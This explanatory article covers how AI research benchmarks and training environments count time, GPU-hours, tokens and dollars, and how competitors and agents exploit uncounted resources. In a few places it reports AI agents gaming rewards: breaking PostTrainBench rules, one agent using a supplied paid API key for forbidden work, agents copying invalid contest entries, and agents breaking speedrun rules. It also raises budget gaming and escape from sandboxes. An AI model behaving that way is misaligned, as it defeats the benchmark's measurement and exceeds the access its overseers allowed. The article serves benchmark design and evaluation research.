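# Time and compute budgets in AI research benchmarks and training environments

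## What budgets are for in AI research benchmarks

A budget in an AI research benchmark limits how much of a stated resource an AI system may use on a research task. The resource can be hours, dollars, training steps, tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) or GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour on one graphics processor. Designers set budgets because a system can often get a better result by computing for longer, and because computing costs money.

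AI research benchmarks test research agents, which are AI systems that plan, run and revise machine learning experiments by themselves. A typical research agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the output. The agent writes training code, runs it, looks at the result and tries something else, often for hours.

A benchmark is one or more tasks with an automatic score that researchers use to evaluate an AI agent. A training environment has the same parts, but developers use the score as a reward to train the agent, which makes highly rewarded behavior more likely. Both are open to reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way the task's designers did not intend, for example by training a model on the answers to the test it will be scored on. Budget gaming is reward hacking aimed at the budget, in which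 the agent uses time or compute that is not recorded or makes the recorded amount too low.

People are interested in these benchmarks largely because AI systems might speed up AI research itself. Owen (2026) concluded in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that they can't yet automate it, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. Yi and Gosai (2026) reached a similar conclusion in December in *Introducing RSI Bench*, using 45 tasks from across AI development. How widely these conclusions apply depends partly on how much compute the agents had.

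### PostTrainBench, a ten-hour budget on one GPU

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can carry out post-training in 10 hours on one H100, a data-center GPU made by Nvidia. Post-training turns a base language model, which only predicts the next token, into something useful for other tasks. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists its main methods as fine-tuning on example answers, fine-tuning on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

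Each run pairs one of four small base models (1.7 to 4 billion parameters) with one of seven target benchmarks, which makes 28 pairs. The agent gets the model, the target, the GPU and internet access, but no starter code, training data or suggested settings. It submits a trained model, which is scored on the target's test questions. The agent may not train on those questions, tamper with the evaluation or submit a different model. A second language model checks each run for cheating, and a run that it flags gets the untrained base model's score. Agents did break these rules, sometimes in ways that are relevant to the budget.

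At the March 2026 release, the best agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, running in the company's Claude Code scaffold. The table gives its scores in percent, averaged over the four models. The last column gives the scores of the official instruction-tuned versions, which the models' developers made from the same base models.

| Target benchmark | Subject | Untrained base models | Best agent | Official versions |
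| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| ArenaHard-Writing | creative writing | 1.3 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| BFCL | calling software functions | 1.5 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 8.5 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K | grade-school mathematics | 20.4 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| HealthBench-Easy | medical dialogue | 9.5 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval | Python programming | 12.8 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
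| Weighted average | | 7.5 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Each benchmark's weight is 1 / (official score − base score), rescaled so that the seven weights add up to one. The official versions gained 27.7 points over the base models on GPQA and 83.5 on BFCL, so a point on GPQA counts about three times as much as a point on BFCL.

The 23.2% is less impressive than it looks, because Rank and colleagues got an average of 18.1% without any training, by putting a few worked examples in the base models' prompt. That covers about two thirds of the distance from 7.5% to the best agent's score. Base models often fail these tests because they answer in the wrong format, and the researchers expected agents to reach around 30% fairly easily by fixing that alone. Scores still rose quickly between model releases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5, released that November,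 scored 17.1%. In a later abstract on the website of the machine learning conference ICML, *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9% for the best agent and the same 51.1% for the official versions.

Agents have changed a good deal since then. On RSI Bench, Yi and Gosai score the share of the gap that an agent closes between a working baseline and the best theoretically possible score, so the results are not comparable with PostTrainBench's. The strongest of 13 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 29.7, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 27.4.

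### Why more compute usually raises the score

Compute, meaning computing work or the hardware that does it, helps a machine learning project in several ways. The most obvious is that training the same program on more data or for more steps tends to produce a better model, with diminishing returns. Compute also helps after training. Lambert reproduces a 2024 OpenAI chart in which the o1 model's accuracy on AIME problems rises with both the compute used to train it and the compute it uses while answering.

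More compute also allows more experiments, which compete with longer training when time is fixed. In one logged PostTrainBench run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Gemma-3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to write Python. It started with 203,178 training examples and planned to go through them twice. The job timed out after 5 hours and 43 minutes, when it was 38% complete and had nine hours still to go. The agent cut the data to about a tenth, finished a run, spent some time on a missing configuration file, and measured 28.7% on HumanEval. With 48 minutes left, it trained once more, on 30,000 examples, and reached 37.3%. A few more hours would have let it try several more variants of that last recipe, and a second GPU might have let it run them alongside the long job.

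Repeated attempts also raise an agent's chance of success without making it better at research. If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An idea that works one time in twenty has about a 64% chance of working at least once in twenty tries. The agent still needs some way to recognize the success, and if it picks the best attempt using a noisy measurement, part of the apparent gain will disappear on new test questions.

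Rank and colleagues measured the combined effect by varying the time limit. After one hour, agents averaged about 10–12%, up from 7.5% for the untrained models, and scores kept rising with more time. Claude Opus 4.5 leveled off at around five hours, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max was still improving at ten. Economists call the slope of such a curve the shadow price of the cap, meaning how much the best achievable score rises when the cap rises by one unit. By a rough reading of these results, the first hour added 2.5 to 4.5 points, and the sixth added close to nothing for Claude Opus 4.5.

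A larger budget doesn't always improve an agent's score, because the agent has to be able to use it. Many agents in PostTrainBench stopped well before the ten-hour limit, some within two or three hours. The researchers also tried 20-hour runs but dropped them for this reason. More reasoning did not reliably help either. GPT-5.1 Codex Max used almost twice as many tokens at the high reasoning setting as at the medium one but scored lower, 17.2% against 19.7%. Rank and colleagues suspect that the longer sessions forced the model to compress its working memory more often. The later GPT-5.3 Codex did improve with more reasoning, scoring 17.8% instead of 13.8% while using 2.8 times as many tokens.

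An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps with a further goal. Compute is a natural instrumental goal for a research agent, since more of it helps with almost any research objective, from training a model to write medical advice to training one to call software functions. Determining how strong the incentive to acquire more compute is, and whether a limit weakens it, requires a more formal argument that starts from the curves above.

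### Reasons to set a budget

The most obvious reason to set a budget is that, if compute raises scores, comparing two agents means little unless both had similar amounts of it. PostTrainBench includes a comparison without a shared budget, between models post-trained by agents and the developers' official versions. The agents won in a few places. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, for example, got Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, against 67% for Google's own version. But developers spend thousands of GPU-hours on post-training, and they aim for an assistant that can chat, reason, write code and refuse dangerous requests, while the agent had ten hours and a single benchmark to train for. The difference in budget favors the developers and the difference in objective favors the agent, so the 22-point margin doesn't show which is better at post-training. Scores are much easier to interpret when comparing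 agents that had the same GPU, time limit and target.

Even there, the budget equalizes only the resource it limits. The GPU bill for all 28 pairs is at most about $840 for any agent. Fees for the agent's own language model, paid to the company that serves it, ranged from under $35 to about $910 per run. (One logged task cost $4.62, so "run" here presumably means a pass over all 28 pairs.) The most expensive agent, built on Alibaba's Qwen3 Max, scored 7.4%, marginally below the untrained models, while GPT-5.2 scored 21.4% for under $35. Higher spending did not lead to a higher rank in this case, but it could in another, and measuring GPU time would not reveal it.

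Cost probably decides more budgets than fairness does. Rank and colleagues defend their ten hours as practical for large-scale evaluation. Three passes over the 28 pairs take up to 840 H100-hours per agent, and they could afford three only for the leading agents in their makers' own scaffolds, so they ran the rest once. Repeats matter because the results are noisy. Claude Opus 4.5's average of 17.1% has a standard deviation of 4.5 points across runs, while its nearest neighbors in the ranking are less than one point away. With a fixed sum to spend, a designer who doubles the budget per run halves the number of runs, which makes each agent's average less precise.

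OpenRSI, an open research community, has previewed a benchmark that uses much more compute. Its sample tasks take between 5,815 and 20,864 H100-hours per run. RSI Bench, by comparison, allows up to 12 H100-hours per attempt. Its whole evaluation, in which 13 models made 3 attempts at each of 45 tasks, used at most 21,060 H100-hours, about as much as one run of the largest OpenRSI sample task.

The bigger budget makes the test more realistic. Another purpose of budgets is to measure skill separately from the resources used. Good researchers are good partly because they choose well when they can't run every experiment, and a tight budget tests that choice directly. The agent that spent its first six hours on a job that could not finish in ten made a planning error, and the limit exposed it. Yi and Gosai likewise describe research progress as improving something that already works, under limited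 time and compute, without knowing beforehand what will help. They count stopping early and testing the wrong ideas among their agents' main failures.

The objection to small budgets is that skill with ten GPU-hours may differ from the skill that matters. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen, where two of the PostTrainBench researchers work, calls the benchmark's constraints realistic in *Teaching AI to Improve AI*. The PostTrainBench paper, however, concedes that ten hours on one GPU does not reflect the timelines or distributed hardware of real post-training. Lambert thinks that complete post-training at the frontier is quickly becoming infeasible for groups without large resources, which would make the benchmark even less like real practice. Small budgets can still rank agents correctly if the two skills overlap enough, but nobody has shown how much they overlap. A low score under a small budget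 is weak evidence about what the same agent would do with a thousand GPUs.

The remaining reason is containment. A time limit restricts how much damage an unattended agent can do and how large a bill it can run up. This reason has less support than the others. A limit on GPU time doesn't restrict what the agent can do by other means. PostTrainBench's agents had open internet access and, in some tasks, a key to a paid OpenAI service, which one agent used for work that the rules forbade. PostTrainBench recommends careful sandboxing to guard against such behavior, which means isolating the agent's machine from anything it should not touch. A budget can supplement sandboxing by limiting how long the agent has to escape.

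### Caps and compute-normalized scores

A benchmark designer can apply a budget in two ways. One way is a cap, where the designer's software stops the run or refuses further spending once the agent reaches the limit. PostTrainBench and RSI Bench both use caps. Under a cap, an agent that uses two of its ten hours gets the same credit for the same result as an agent that uses all ten. The other way is a compute-normalized score, which adjusts the result for the resources used, for example by measuring points per dollar or the time needed to reach a target.

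Ranking by score under a time cap can give a different order from ranking by improvement per hour. On PostTrainBench, GPT-5.3 Codex scored 13.8% in an average of 53 minutes at medium reasoning effort and 17.8% in 99 minutes at high effort. High effort scored higher under the cap, but medium effort gained more over the untrained models per hour used, about 7.1 points against 6.2.

The two designs also reward different behavior. Under a cap, an agent gains nothing by using less than the limit. If the cap is binding, meaning that the agent would score higher with more of the resource, it gains by exceeding the limit. The ten-hour cap was probably binding for GPT-5.1 Codex Max, whose curve was still rising, and not for Claude Opus 4.5. A compute-normalized score counts every unit of compute against the agent from the start, so the agent gains by using less, and it gains just as much if a unit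 it used is never recorded.

Either way, the score depends on the meter, meaning the clock, counter or ledger that records how much of the budget a run has used. It also depends on any unmetered resource that helps the score, such as the paid service behind that OpenAI key. An agent with an hour of GPU time left and a model whose output is still useless can look for a better idea or for compute that the meter doesn't record. The central question about any budget is therefore whether it removes the agent's incentive to acquire resources or redirects that incentive toward gaming the accounting.

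## Choosing which resource to count

A budget's unit determines which resources an agent can use without drawing on the budget. For example, a ten-hour limit doesn't count the use of a second GPU, while an agent limited to ten GPU-hours can wait as long as it likes. Designers mostly choose among wall-clock time, GPU-hours, arithmetic operations, tokens, dollars, steps and training data. None of these covers everything that can raise a research agent's score, so some designers combine several.

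### Hours, GPU-hours and operations

Wall-clock time is the easiest unit to measure, and PostTrainBench uses it. However, a time limit means little unless the designer also fixes the hardware. The official machine for Parameter Golf, a 2026 contest run by OpenAI, has eight H100s. In *My Parameter Golf Journey*, SamTruss describes training for ten minutes on a gaming GPU instead. The model did far worse than the organizers' simple baseline.

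Even on identical machines, some competitors can do more work in an hour than others. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, found in its *AI R&D Evaluation Report* that agents can generate and test solutions more than ten times faster than human experts. Agents therefore get many more attempts than humans when both have the same number of hours.

A time budget also runs down while an agent can't work, so anyone who budgets in hours has to decide which interruptions justify extra time. In *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery*, Kim (2026) gave sixteen sessions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 a week each to search a database of 12,499 porous materials for the one that stores methane best. In an earlier two-agent trial, one agent lost 39.2 hours because nobody answered a dialog box about account limits. In the main study, Kim extended every deadline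 by 4.5 hours after a server migration, and gave one agent another 24.7 hours to make up for faults in the control software.

RSI Bench limits GPU-hours instead of hours. Ten GPU-hours last ten hours on one GPU and 75 minutes on eight, so an agent can't get extra computing by working in parallel. The limit doesn't cover computing done outside the GPUs it counts, including work on CPUs and by the agent's own language model, which usually runs on its provider's machines. An idle H100 also uses up the budget as fast as a busy one, so an agent that writes efficient training code gets more training out of the same budget. That is usually fine, because writing efficient code is part of the skill that designers want to test.

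Measurements of machine-hours can be badly wrong. Kim's agents ran their simulations on ordinary processors, so Kim capped each agent at 1,610 CPU-hours; simulating the whole database would have taken an estimated 22,873. Kim first measured usage from the records of the cluster's scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines. In the trial, those records understated compute by more than a factor of two, so Kim switched to the records of completed jobs. With the scheduler's records, an agent could have used over 3,200 CPU-hours without breaking any rules.

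Arithmetic operations, often called FLOPs, are the additions and multiplications that a computation needs. The count is the same on a slow machine as on a fast one, so it is a good unit for comparing work on different hardware. Researchers usually estimate that training takes about six operations per parameter for every token the model processes.

Designers rarely cap the number of operations. The organizers of BabyLM, a yearly contest in training language models on about as much text as a child encounters, considered such a cap and decided against it. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) explain in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that counting operations is technically harder than counting words and could discourage people from entering. They also doubt that the entries use more computation than a child's brain does. For research agents, a cap on operations would fail to reward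 code that performs the same operations in less time.

### Tokens and dollars

Tokens measure a language model's work, and the company serving the model normally reports the count with each response. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses output tokens to test how well models divide their effort. A model gets one token budget for six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning, and it has no tools.

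For models with a separate reasoning mode, the researchers counted the reasoning toward the budget but not a second call that turned it into a properly formatted answer. A model might have kept solving problems in the uncounted call, so they switched reasoning off there, withheld the original problem statements, and told the model not to solve anything from scratch. They checked 300 of these calls by hand and found no new work on a problem in any of them.

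An output-token budget does not limit input tokens, which matters a lot for agents because the language model must process the run's whole history again at each call. Providers cache the processed history and charge a reduced rate for re-reading it. These cache reads are individually cheap but numerous. In Kim's trial, they far outnumbered the billable tokens and made up 59% of the cost. A cap of 32 million tokens per agent would not have controlled spending, so Kim added a cap of $280 on each agent's language-model fees, including cache reads.

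The dollar cap mattered more than the deadline. It stopped twelve of the sixteen agents, and the other four ended by filing their final reports. No agent was active for more than 79 of its 168 hours. Calling this a one-week study would mislead readers about the budget, even though the deadline was one week. Another day would not have helped the twelve agents that reached the cap, but another $50 might have.

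Dollars are the most general of these units, because one budget can cover both GPU rental and model fees and let the agent decide how to divide the money. But prices change, and the same $280 buys more tokens after a price cut, so two results from different months are hard to compare unless the researchers apply a single price list to both. A dollar budget also doesn't count anything that someone else pays for, like the OpenAI key that PostTrainBench supplied for some tasks. Outsiders often can't check the spending either. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit which found that reports on agent evaluations often leave out cost details.

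### Steps and training data

Benchmark designers decide what counts as a step. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 18 machine learning tasks, each with working code to improve, and allows 100 steps per run. A step is one execution of the task's validation command, which trains or tests the modified code and reports a score. An execution that crashes still counts as a step. Calls to the language model for generating ideas, keeping notes or editing code don't count toward the limit.

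This definition suits the researchers' aim of comparing search strategies, such as always building on the best result so far or exploring several branches at once, without penalizing agents for thinking longer between experiments. They also gave all six agents the same language model and code editor. This step budget doesn't limit how much computing each step uses, so they chose tasks whose validation run finishes within 40 minutes on one GPU. Even so, 100 steps can take anywhere from a few GPU-hours to about 67.

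Zou and colleagues recorded tokens and wall-clock time without capping them, and neither was significantly associated with the final score. Uncapped deliberation therefore doesn't seem to have distorted this comparison. But the six agents tested were existing ones that all used GPT-5.4, and an agent that had learned to take advantage of uncapped deliberation might behave differently.

Wang and colleagues count actions in the part of R³-Bench where models can use tools. A command uses one action if it performs any computation, no matter how much. Searching a file for a word uses one action, and so does running a Python program that tests thousands of candidate answers. Writing that program to a file doesn't use an action. A command that fails or times out still does, and once the budget runs out, the agent can save answers it already has but can't compute anything further. An agent with few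 actions left therefore does best to fit as much computation as possible into each one. This accounting is consistent and easy to check, but it reflects the number of times an agent runs a computation more than the total amount of computation it uses.

Actions that don't count against the budget do little harm when they use few resources and can't replace the work that does count. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes AI agents working on Parameter Golf with a tool that submits a training script for a trial. Only that tool uses GPUs. The agents can check a script's syntax and file size as often as they like before submitting it, so they waste less GPU time on scripts that can't run.

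Training data is the remaining unit, and there are two ways to count it. Corpus size is the amount of text available for training, and exposure is the amount the model processes during training, including repeats. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a thousand-word article that a model reads ten times, which adds a thousand words to the corpus and ten thousand to the exposure. BabyLM caps both, but neither cap limits the size of the model or the number of experiments that a competitor runs before the final one.

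### A ten-hour run in every unit

To see how far apart the units are, take a run of the size that PostTrainBench allows, in which an agent has one H100 for ten hours and trains a model with 4 billion parameters. The following figures need some assumptions:

- An H100 rents for $2.75 an hour. *Negative Results & Insights* (2026), a Parameter Golf competitor's log, gives about $22 an hour for a machine with eight.
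- The GPU can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the usual 16-bit precision, and the training job achieves 40% of that.
- The agent calls its language model 100 times. Each call adds 500 tokens of new input and 500 tokens of output to the history.
- The provider charges $5 per million tokens of new input, $25 per million tokens of output and $0.50 per million cache reads. These prices are illustrative.

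| Unit | Amount | Calculation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wall-clock time | 10 hours | |
| GPU-hours | 10 H100-hours | 1 GPU × 10 hours |
| Arithmetic operations | 1.4 × 10^19 | 10^15 per second × 36,000 seconds × 40% |
| Training data (exposure) | 600 million tokens | operations ÷ (6 × 4 billion parameters) |
| Training steps | 1,200 | 500,000 tokens per step |
| Validation runs | 15 | 40 minutes each, with no other GPU use |
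| Agent's tokens, output only | 50,000 | 100 calls × 500 |
| Agent's tokens, cache reads included | about 5 million | the history grows to 100,000 tokens |
| Dollars | about $31.50 | $27.50 for the GPU, $4 for the language model |

The figures for operations, training data and training steps are upper limits because they assume that the GPU trains for the full ten hours, while a real agent spends part of that time debugging. The agent could instead spend the ten hours on validation runs, and it could fit in many more of them if each took less than 40 minutes.

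The two token counts differ by a factor of about 100, so a "token budget" is almost meaningless without a definition. Cache reads make up about 62% of the language-model fees in this example, close to Kim's 59%. The fees are a small part of the total here, but PostTrainBench's most expensive agent ran up about $32.50 in fees per task. That was more than the GPU cost, so counting only GPU-hours would have missed over half of that agent's bill.

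The choice of unit also determines what an agent gains from making its training code more efficient. If it rewrites the code to raise GPU utilization from 40% to 60% of peak, it can train on 900 million tokens instead of 600 million with the same hours, GPU-hours and dollars. Under a cap on operations or exposure, it would only finish sooner.

### The clock in the NanoGPT speedrun

People competed under limits like these before AI agents did, and their contests show what happens when organizers count one resource and leave others free. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) sorts several of these contests by whether they fix the size of the model, the data or the result to reach.

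Competitors in the NanoGPT speedrun train a small language model to a set level of accuracy on eight H100s, and the fastest run holds the record. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes how the record fell from about 3 minutes to 2 minutes 20 seconds during 2025. Much of the improvement came from ordinary research, such as mixing a little of the previous token's representation into the current one, which helps the model learn faster while adding almost no computation.

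The organizers did not, however, time compilation, the step before training in which software called a compiler translates the program into faster instructions for the GPU. One compiler setting searched for better instructions for about 25 minutes and saved about 3 seconds of training. With the record near three minutes, competitors were compiling for more than eight times the length of the run to improve their time by less than 2%, which made sense only because compilation didn't count.

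After the 21st record, the organizers banned the setting, according to *modded-nanogpt*, the project's public code and rules. They also closed a second loophole at that time. The first ten training steps had been untimed so that the GPU software could warm up, but those steps also trained the model. The new rule allows an untimed warm-up only on dummy data, which added 0.85 seconds to the record. Ordinary compilation is still untimed and takes around seven minutes on the first run, according to a later version of *modded-nanogpt*.

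MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark that times how quickly computer systems train a model to a required quality, starts the clock when the system first touches the training data. Setup and compilation time before that point is excluded, but only up to a limit. This avoids penalizing competitors for one-off setup while preventing them from moving unlimited work into it.

### Repeated data in BabyLM

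At first, in 2023, the BabyLM challenge limited only the size of the training corpus, to 10 million or 100 million words depending on the track. Competitors could train on the text as many times as they liked. *Call for Papers -- The BabyLM Challenge* (2023) gives three reasons: models trained on so little text usually need several passes to perform their best, people can also return to their memories of language, and the organizers wanted to leave competitors as much freedom as possible.

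Competitors used that freedom to train for much longer. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that the winning model processed about as many samples as BERT, a Google model from 2018, with a training set only about 3% as large. Some entries made hundreds of passes over the text. The organizers found the result interesting but contrary to their aims, because no child hears everything hundreds of times and few university groups can afford that much training.

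They still set no limit for 2024. *The 2nd BabyLM Challenge* (2024) said that making more than a couple of passes over the data normally brings minor gains at most. But *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu et al., 2024) compared that year's entries and found that models trained with more operations scored higher, even after adjusting for model type and track (p < 0.01). This is a correlation, and teams with more hardware may also have been better in other ways, but it raised doubts about whether the top entries had better ideas or just more compute.

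Since 2025, the BabyLM organizers have capped the number of words a model may see in training, counting repeats, at 100 million in the small track and 1 billion in the others. These caps equal ten passes over the standard corpora. *BabyLM Turns 3* (2025) notes that the organizers count words instead of passes because competitors may define a pass differently.

The 2026 rules also allow a helper model to teach the competing model, which creates another possible way around the word limit. Competitors can fine-tune the helper without restriction, so it could bring in knowledge from far more than 100 million words. Choshen and colleagues therefore count the text the helper writes toward the competing model's word limit and cap the number of numerical rewards it may give. The helper may not pass on its internal states, and it may pass on its full probabilities only if its own training data counts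 toward the limit. These rules restrict the helper's output, but a good helper can still fit a lot of outside knowledge into a limited number of words.

BabyLM still does not limit the number of operations. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) gives this as a reason to test recursive models on BabyLM, since they apply the same layers several times and so do more computing with the same data and parameters. Choshen and colleagues admit that rich groups can still run more preliminary experiments, but accept this because those experiments produce training recipes that poorer groups can reuse the following year.

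### Three limits in Parameter Golf

OpenAI's Parameter Golf competition ran from March 18 to April 30, 2026. Its terms allowed ten minutes of training on eight H100s, using a fixed dataset, and capped the combined size of the trained model and its training code at 16 megabytes. Evaluation had a separate ten-minute limit on the same hardware. *Record submissions*, a guide for competitors, calls the two time limits the "10+10 rule". The score was the number of bits the model needed to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower was better. Over the six weeks, competitors reduced the best verified score from 1.2244 to 1.058.

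Many of the gains came from shifting work to whichever resource was least constrained. Storing each model weight in six bits instead of eight freed roughly 4 megabytes, which competitors used to add two layers and make layers wider. Some ran the same layers several times, which takes more computing time but no extra file space. Both are sensible responses to a size limit, and storing weights in fewer bits is also useful for running models on phones.

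The evaluation limit was loose enough that competitors could improve their scores by using more compute during evaluation. The baseline program cut the test text into blocks of 1,024 tokens and scored each block separately, so the model had almost no context for the first words of a block. Competitors moved a window along the text 64 tokens at a time, which gave each scored token at least 960 tokens of context. According to Paudel and Sheshappanavar, this took 16 times as many passes through the model and improved the score by 0.032 without changing the model. That is about a fifth of the total improvement over the contest.

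Other competitors let the model keep training during evaluation. In the version that OpenAI highlights, the model is scored on each passage before it trains on it, so it never trains on text it has yet to be tested on. These entries in effect used the ten minutes of evaluation as extra training time. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes them as valid but in need of careful review, since a small change in the order of scoring and training would let the model train on the answers.

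### Where adaptation becomes cheating

Most of these competitors weren't cheating, which would mean breaking a rule, hiding what a run used, or getting access to the test answers. The speedrunners who compiled for 25 minutes and the BabyLM teams that repeated their data hundreds of times openly used a resource that the rules didn't limit. But the score no longer measured what the organizers wanted, so the appropriate remedy was to change the rule for everyone, as both groups of organizers eventually did.

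A limit on training time may not cover development. Parameter Golf limits training to ten minutes, but the log that supplied the H100 price above covers about 24 hours of experiments on eight H100s, at a cost of around $530. Those 24 hours are 144 times the training limit, and the rules allow them. A Parameter Golf score therefore measures how well a training recipe works in ten minutes, but is a poor guide to how much compute went into finding it. This would be a serious omission in a benchmark of research agents, because finding the recipe is the skill being tested. PostTrainBench's ten-hour limit covers both the search and the final training run.

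The contest did restrict one practice during development. A competitor who tries thousands of random seeds, the numbers that set a run's chance elements, will eventually get a lucky score. *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*, a question-and-answer page about the rules, treats doing this without disclosure as an unfair way to bring in extra compute. It permits ordinary tuning and otherwise asks competitors to use their judgment. The same page closes a gap between two of the limits by letting an entry use training data during evaluation only if the data fits within the 16 megabytes.

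Paudel and Sheshappanavar excluded 48 of 1,478 scored entries from their analysis because scores below 0.9 were implausibly good. They suspect that information from the test text had leaked into these models.

Other cases were harder to judge. A reviewer objected to an entry from newjordan (2026) that combined the model's predictions with a cache. The entry calculated the combined probability only for the token that came next, which a model can't know when it is writing new text. The reviewer guessed that this shortcut only saved time, and that a full version would score about the same if it fit within the evaluation limit, so the disagreement was largely about computation the entry had skipped. newjordan protested that the entry had lost its place in the queue because it was closed instead of commented on. Its place mattered because a record had to beat everything submitted earlier.

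OpenAI received hundreds of submissions on some days and built an AI system to flag doubtful ones for human review. Most competitors were using coding agents, and when an invalid entry got an unusually good score, other competitors' agents sometimes copied its idea. Agents have also broken the speedrun's rules. The company Prime Intellect ran two agents on it, and its staff stepped in when they did so.

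## Setting the size of the budget and telling the agent about it

The size of the budget partly determines which ability a benchmark measures. The score depends mostly on how efficiently the agent works when the budget is small, and more on how hard a problem it can solve when the budget is large. Designers also have to decide whether to tell the agent its limit. Their choice changes how the agent can plan and what a comparison between two budgets means.

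### Scores at different token budgets

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has the broadest evidence on how scores change with budget. Its paper *More compute, more capability* tested frontier models with unusually large token budgets on tasks in cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, academic knowledge and healthcare. It tracked how each model's success changed as the budget grew, rather than scoring the model once at a fixed limit.

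Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two software benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, raising the budget to as much as 5 million tokens improved performance by about 22%. On HealthBench, which grades medical conversations, every model's performance leveled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and help little when feedback is weak. A research agent can check its work by training a model and testing it, so its scores probably respond to the budget more like software scores than healthcare scores.

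An earlier study with the security company Irregular, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, found that success on cybersecurity tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. If success at a budget *B* is *a* + *b* log₂ *B*, the success gained per extra token is *b* / (*B* ln 2), which halves whenever the budget doubles. For example, if a doubling adds 5 points, an agent with 1 million tokens per attempt needs another 1 million to gain them, while an agent with 32 million needs another 32 million. On a curve like this, a larger budget keeps helping until the agent solves every task, so the designer has to decide when the extra gain is no longer worth the money.

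That point may come at a larger budget than was assumed in older benchmarks. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and at the 50-million limit a run cost around $10 on average and never more than $60. Most of the cost of a large evaluation comes from running many tasks several times each.

A fixed cap also cuts off the longest tasks first, because the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, although with a lot of scatter. One of AISI's simulated network attacks would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a failure at 5 million would have revealed almost nothing about the model.

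Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones did. AISI summarizes a model's ability by its 80% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human if the model completes it 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon of the best current models on cybersecurity tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. The growth trend in time horizons across the past year's models was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A benchmark that keeps the same token cap for years will therefore tend to understate the newest models' ability most and make progress look slower than it is.

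Comparisons between AI systems and people also depend on the budget. METR (2026) proposes measuring an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which humans become more cost-effective than the agent. On the NanoGPT speedrun, METR estimates that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. A benchmark with a single budget could favor either the agent or humans, depending on whether that budget is below or above the horizon.

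### Research tasks with more money or time

The FrontierML benchmark, which the company Induction Labs published in October 2026, varies the budget on 21 long machine learning tasks. Agents get a 12-hour session on a machine without a GPU and $10, $50 or $200 to spend on compute and data. EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) reports that raising the budget from $10 to $50 lifted Claude Opus 5.5's score from 45.4 to 52.4, and that the $200 budget brought it to 58.8. Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 25.5 on the smallest budget to 29.6 on the largest.

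These results fit the logarithmic pattern well. Claude Opus 5.5 gained about 3.0 points per doubling of the budget between $10 and $50, and about 3.2 between $50 and $200. Its gain per dollar fell from about 0.18 points to 0.04. Kimi K3.1 Pro gained slightly less than one point per doubling, so the gap between the two models widened from 19.9 points to 29.2. The ranking and the direction of the effect are the same at every budget here, but the size of the lead depends partly on the budget.

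*RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) gave less clear results. In its environment, an agent improves a 35-billion-parameter model and the scaffold it runs in by paying for training, testing and other services. Most runs had a budget of $500. The researchers repeated four of them with $1,000 each, using Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on two coding benchmarks. Three of the four scores went up, but both of Astra's gains were small (7 more successes in 300 attempts and 5 more in 267). On Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 5 spent $868.65 instead of $440.11 and scored 6 points lower.

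None of the $1,000 runs used up its money, and each combination of agent, benchmark and budget had only one run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and found that a model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked, even with a fixed agent. RSIGym reduces this variation by testing each finished system three times per task, but the research that produces the system also varies. Astra's gains of about 2 points could easily be luck, and so could much of Opus 5's loss. These four pairs are too few to show whether doubling the budget helps.

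PostTrainBench's comparison of time limits has a different problem. Its prompt states the limit and gives the agent a timer, so a one-hour run and a ten-hour run differ in how much time the agent is told it has, as well as in when the software stops it. GPT-5.1 Codex Max's score kept rising with longer limits, up to ten hours, but Rank and colleagues found that its runs averaged only about four hours at the default reasoning setting. At most two in five runs can therefore have reached the ten-hour limit. Those runs may account for the late gains, or the agent may have planned bigger training jobs because it knew it had ten hours. The rising score is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that the limit constrained this agent.

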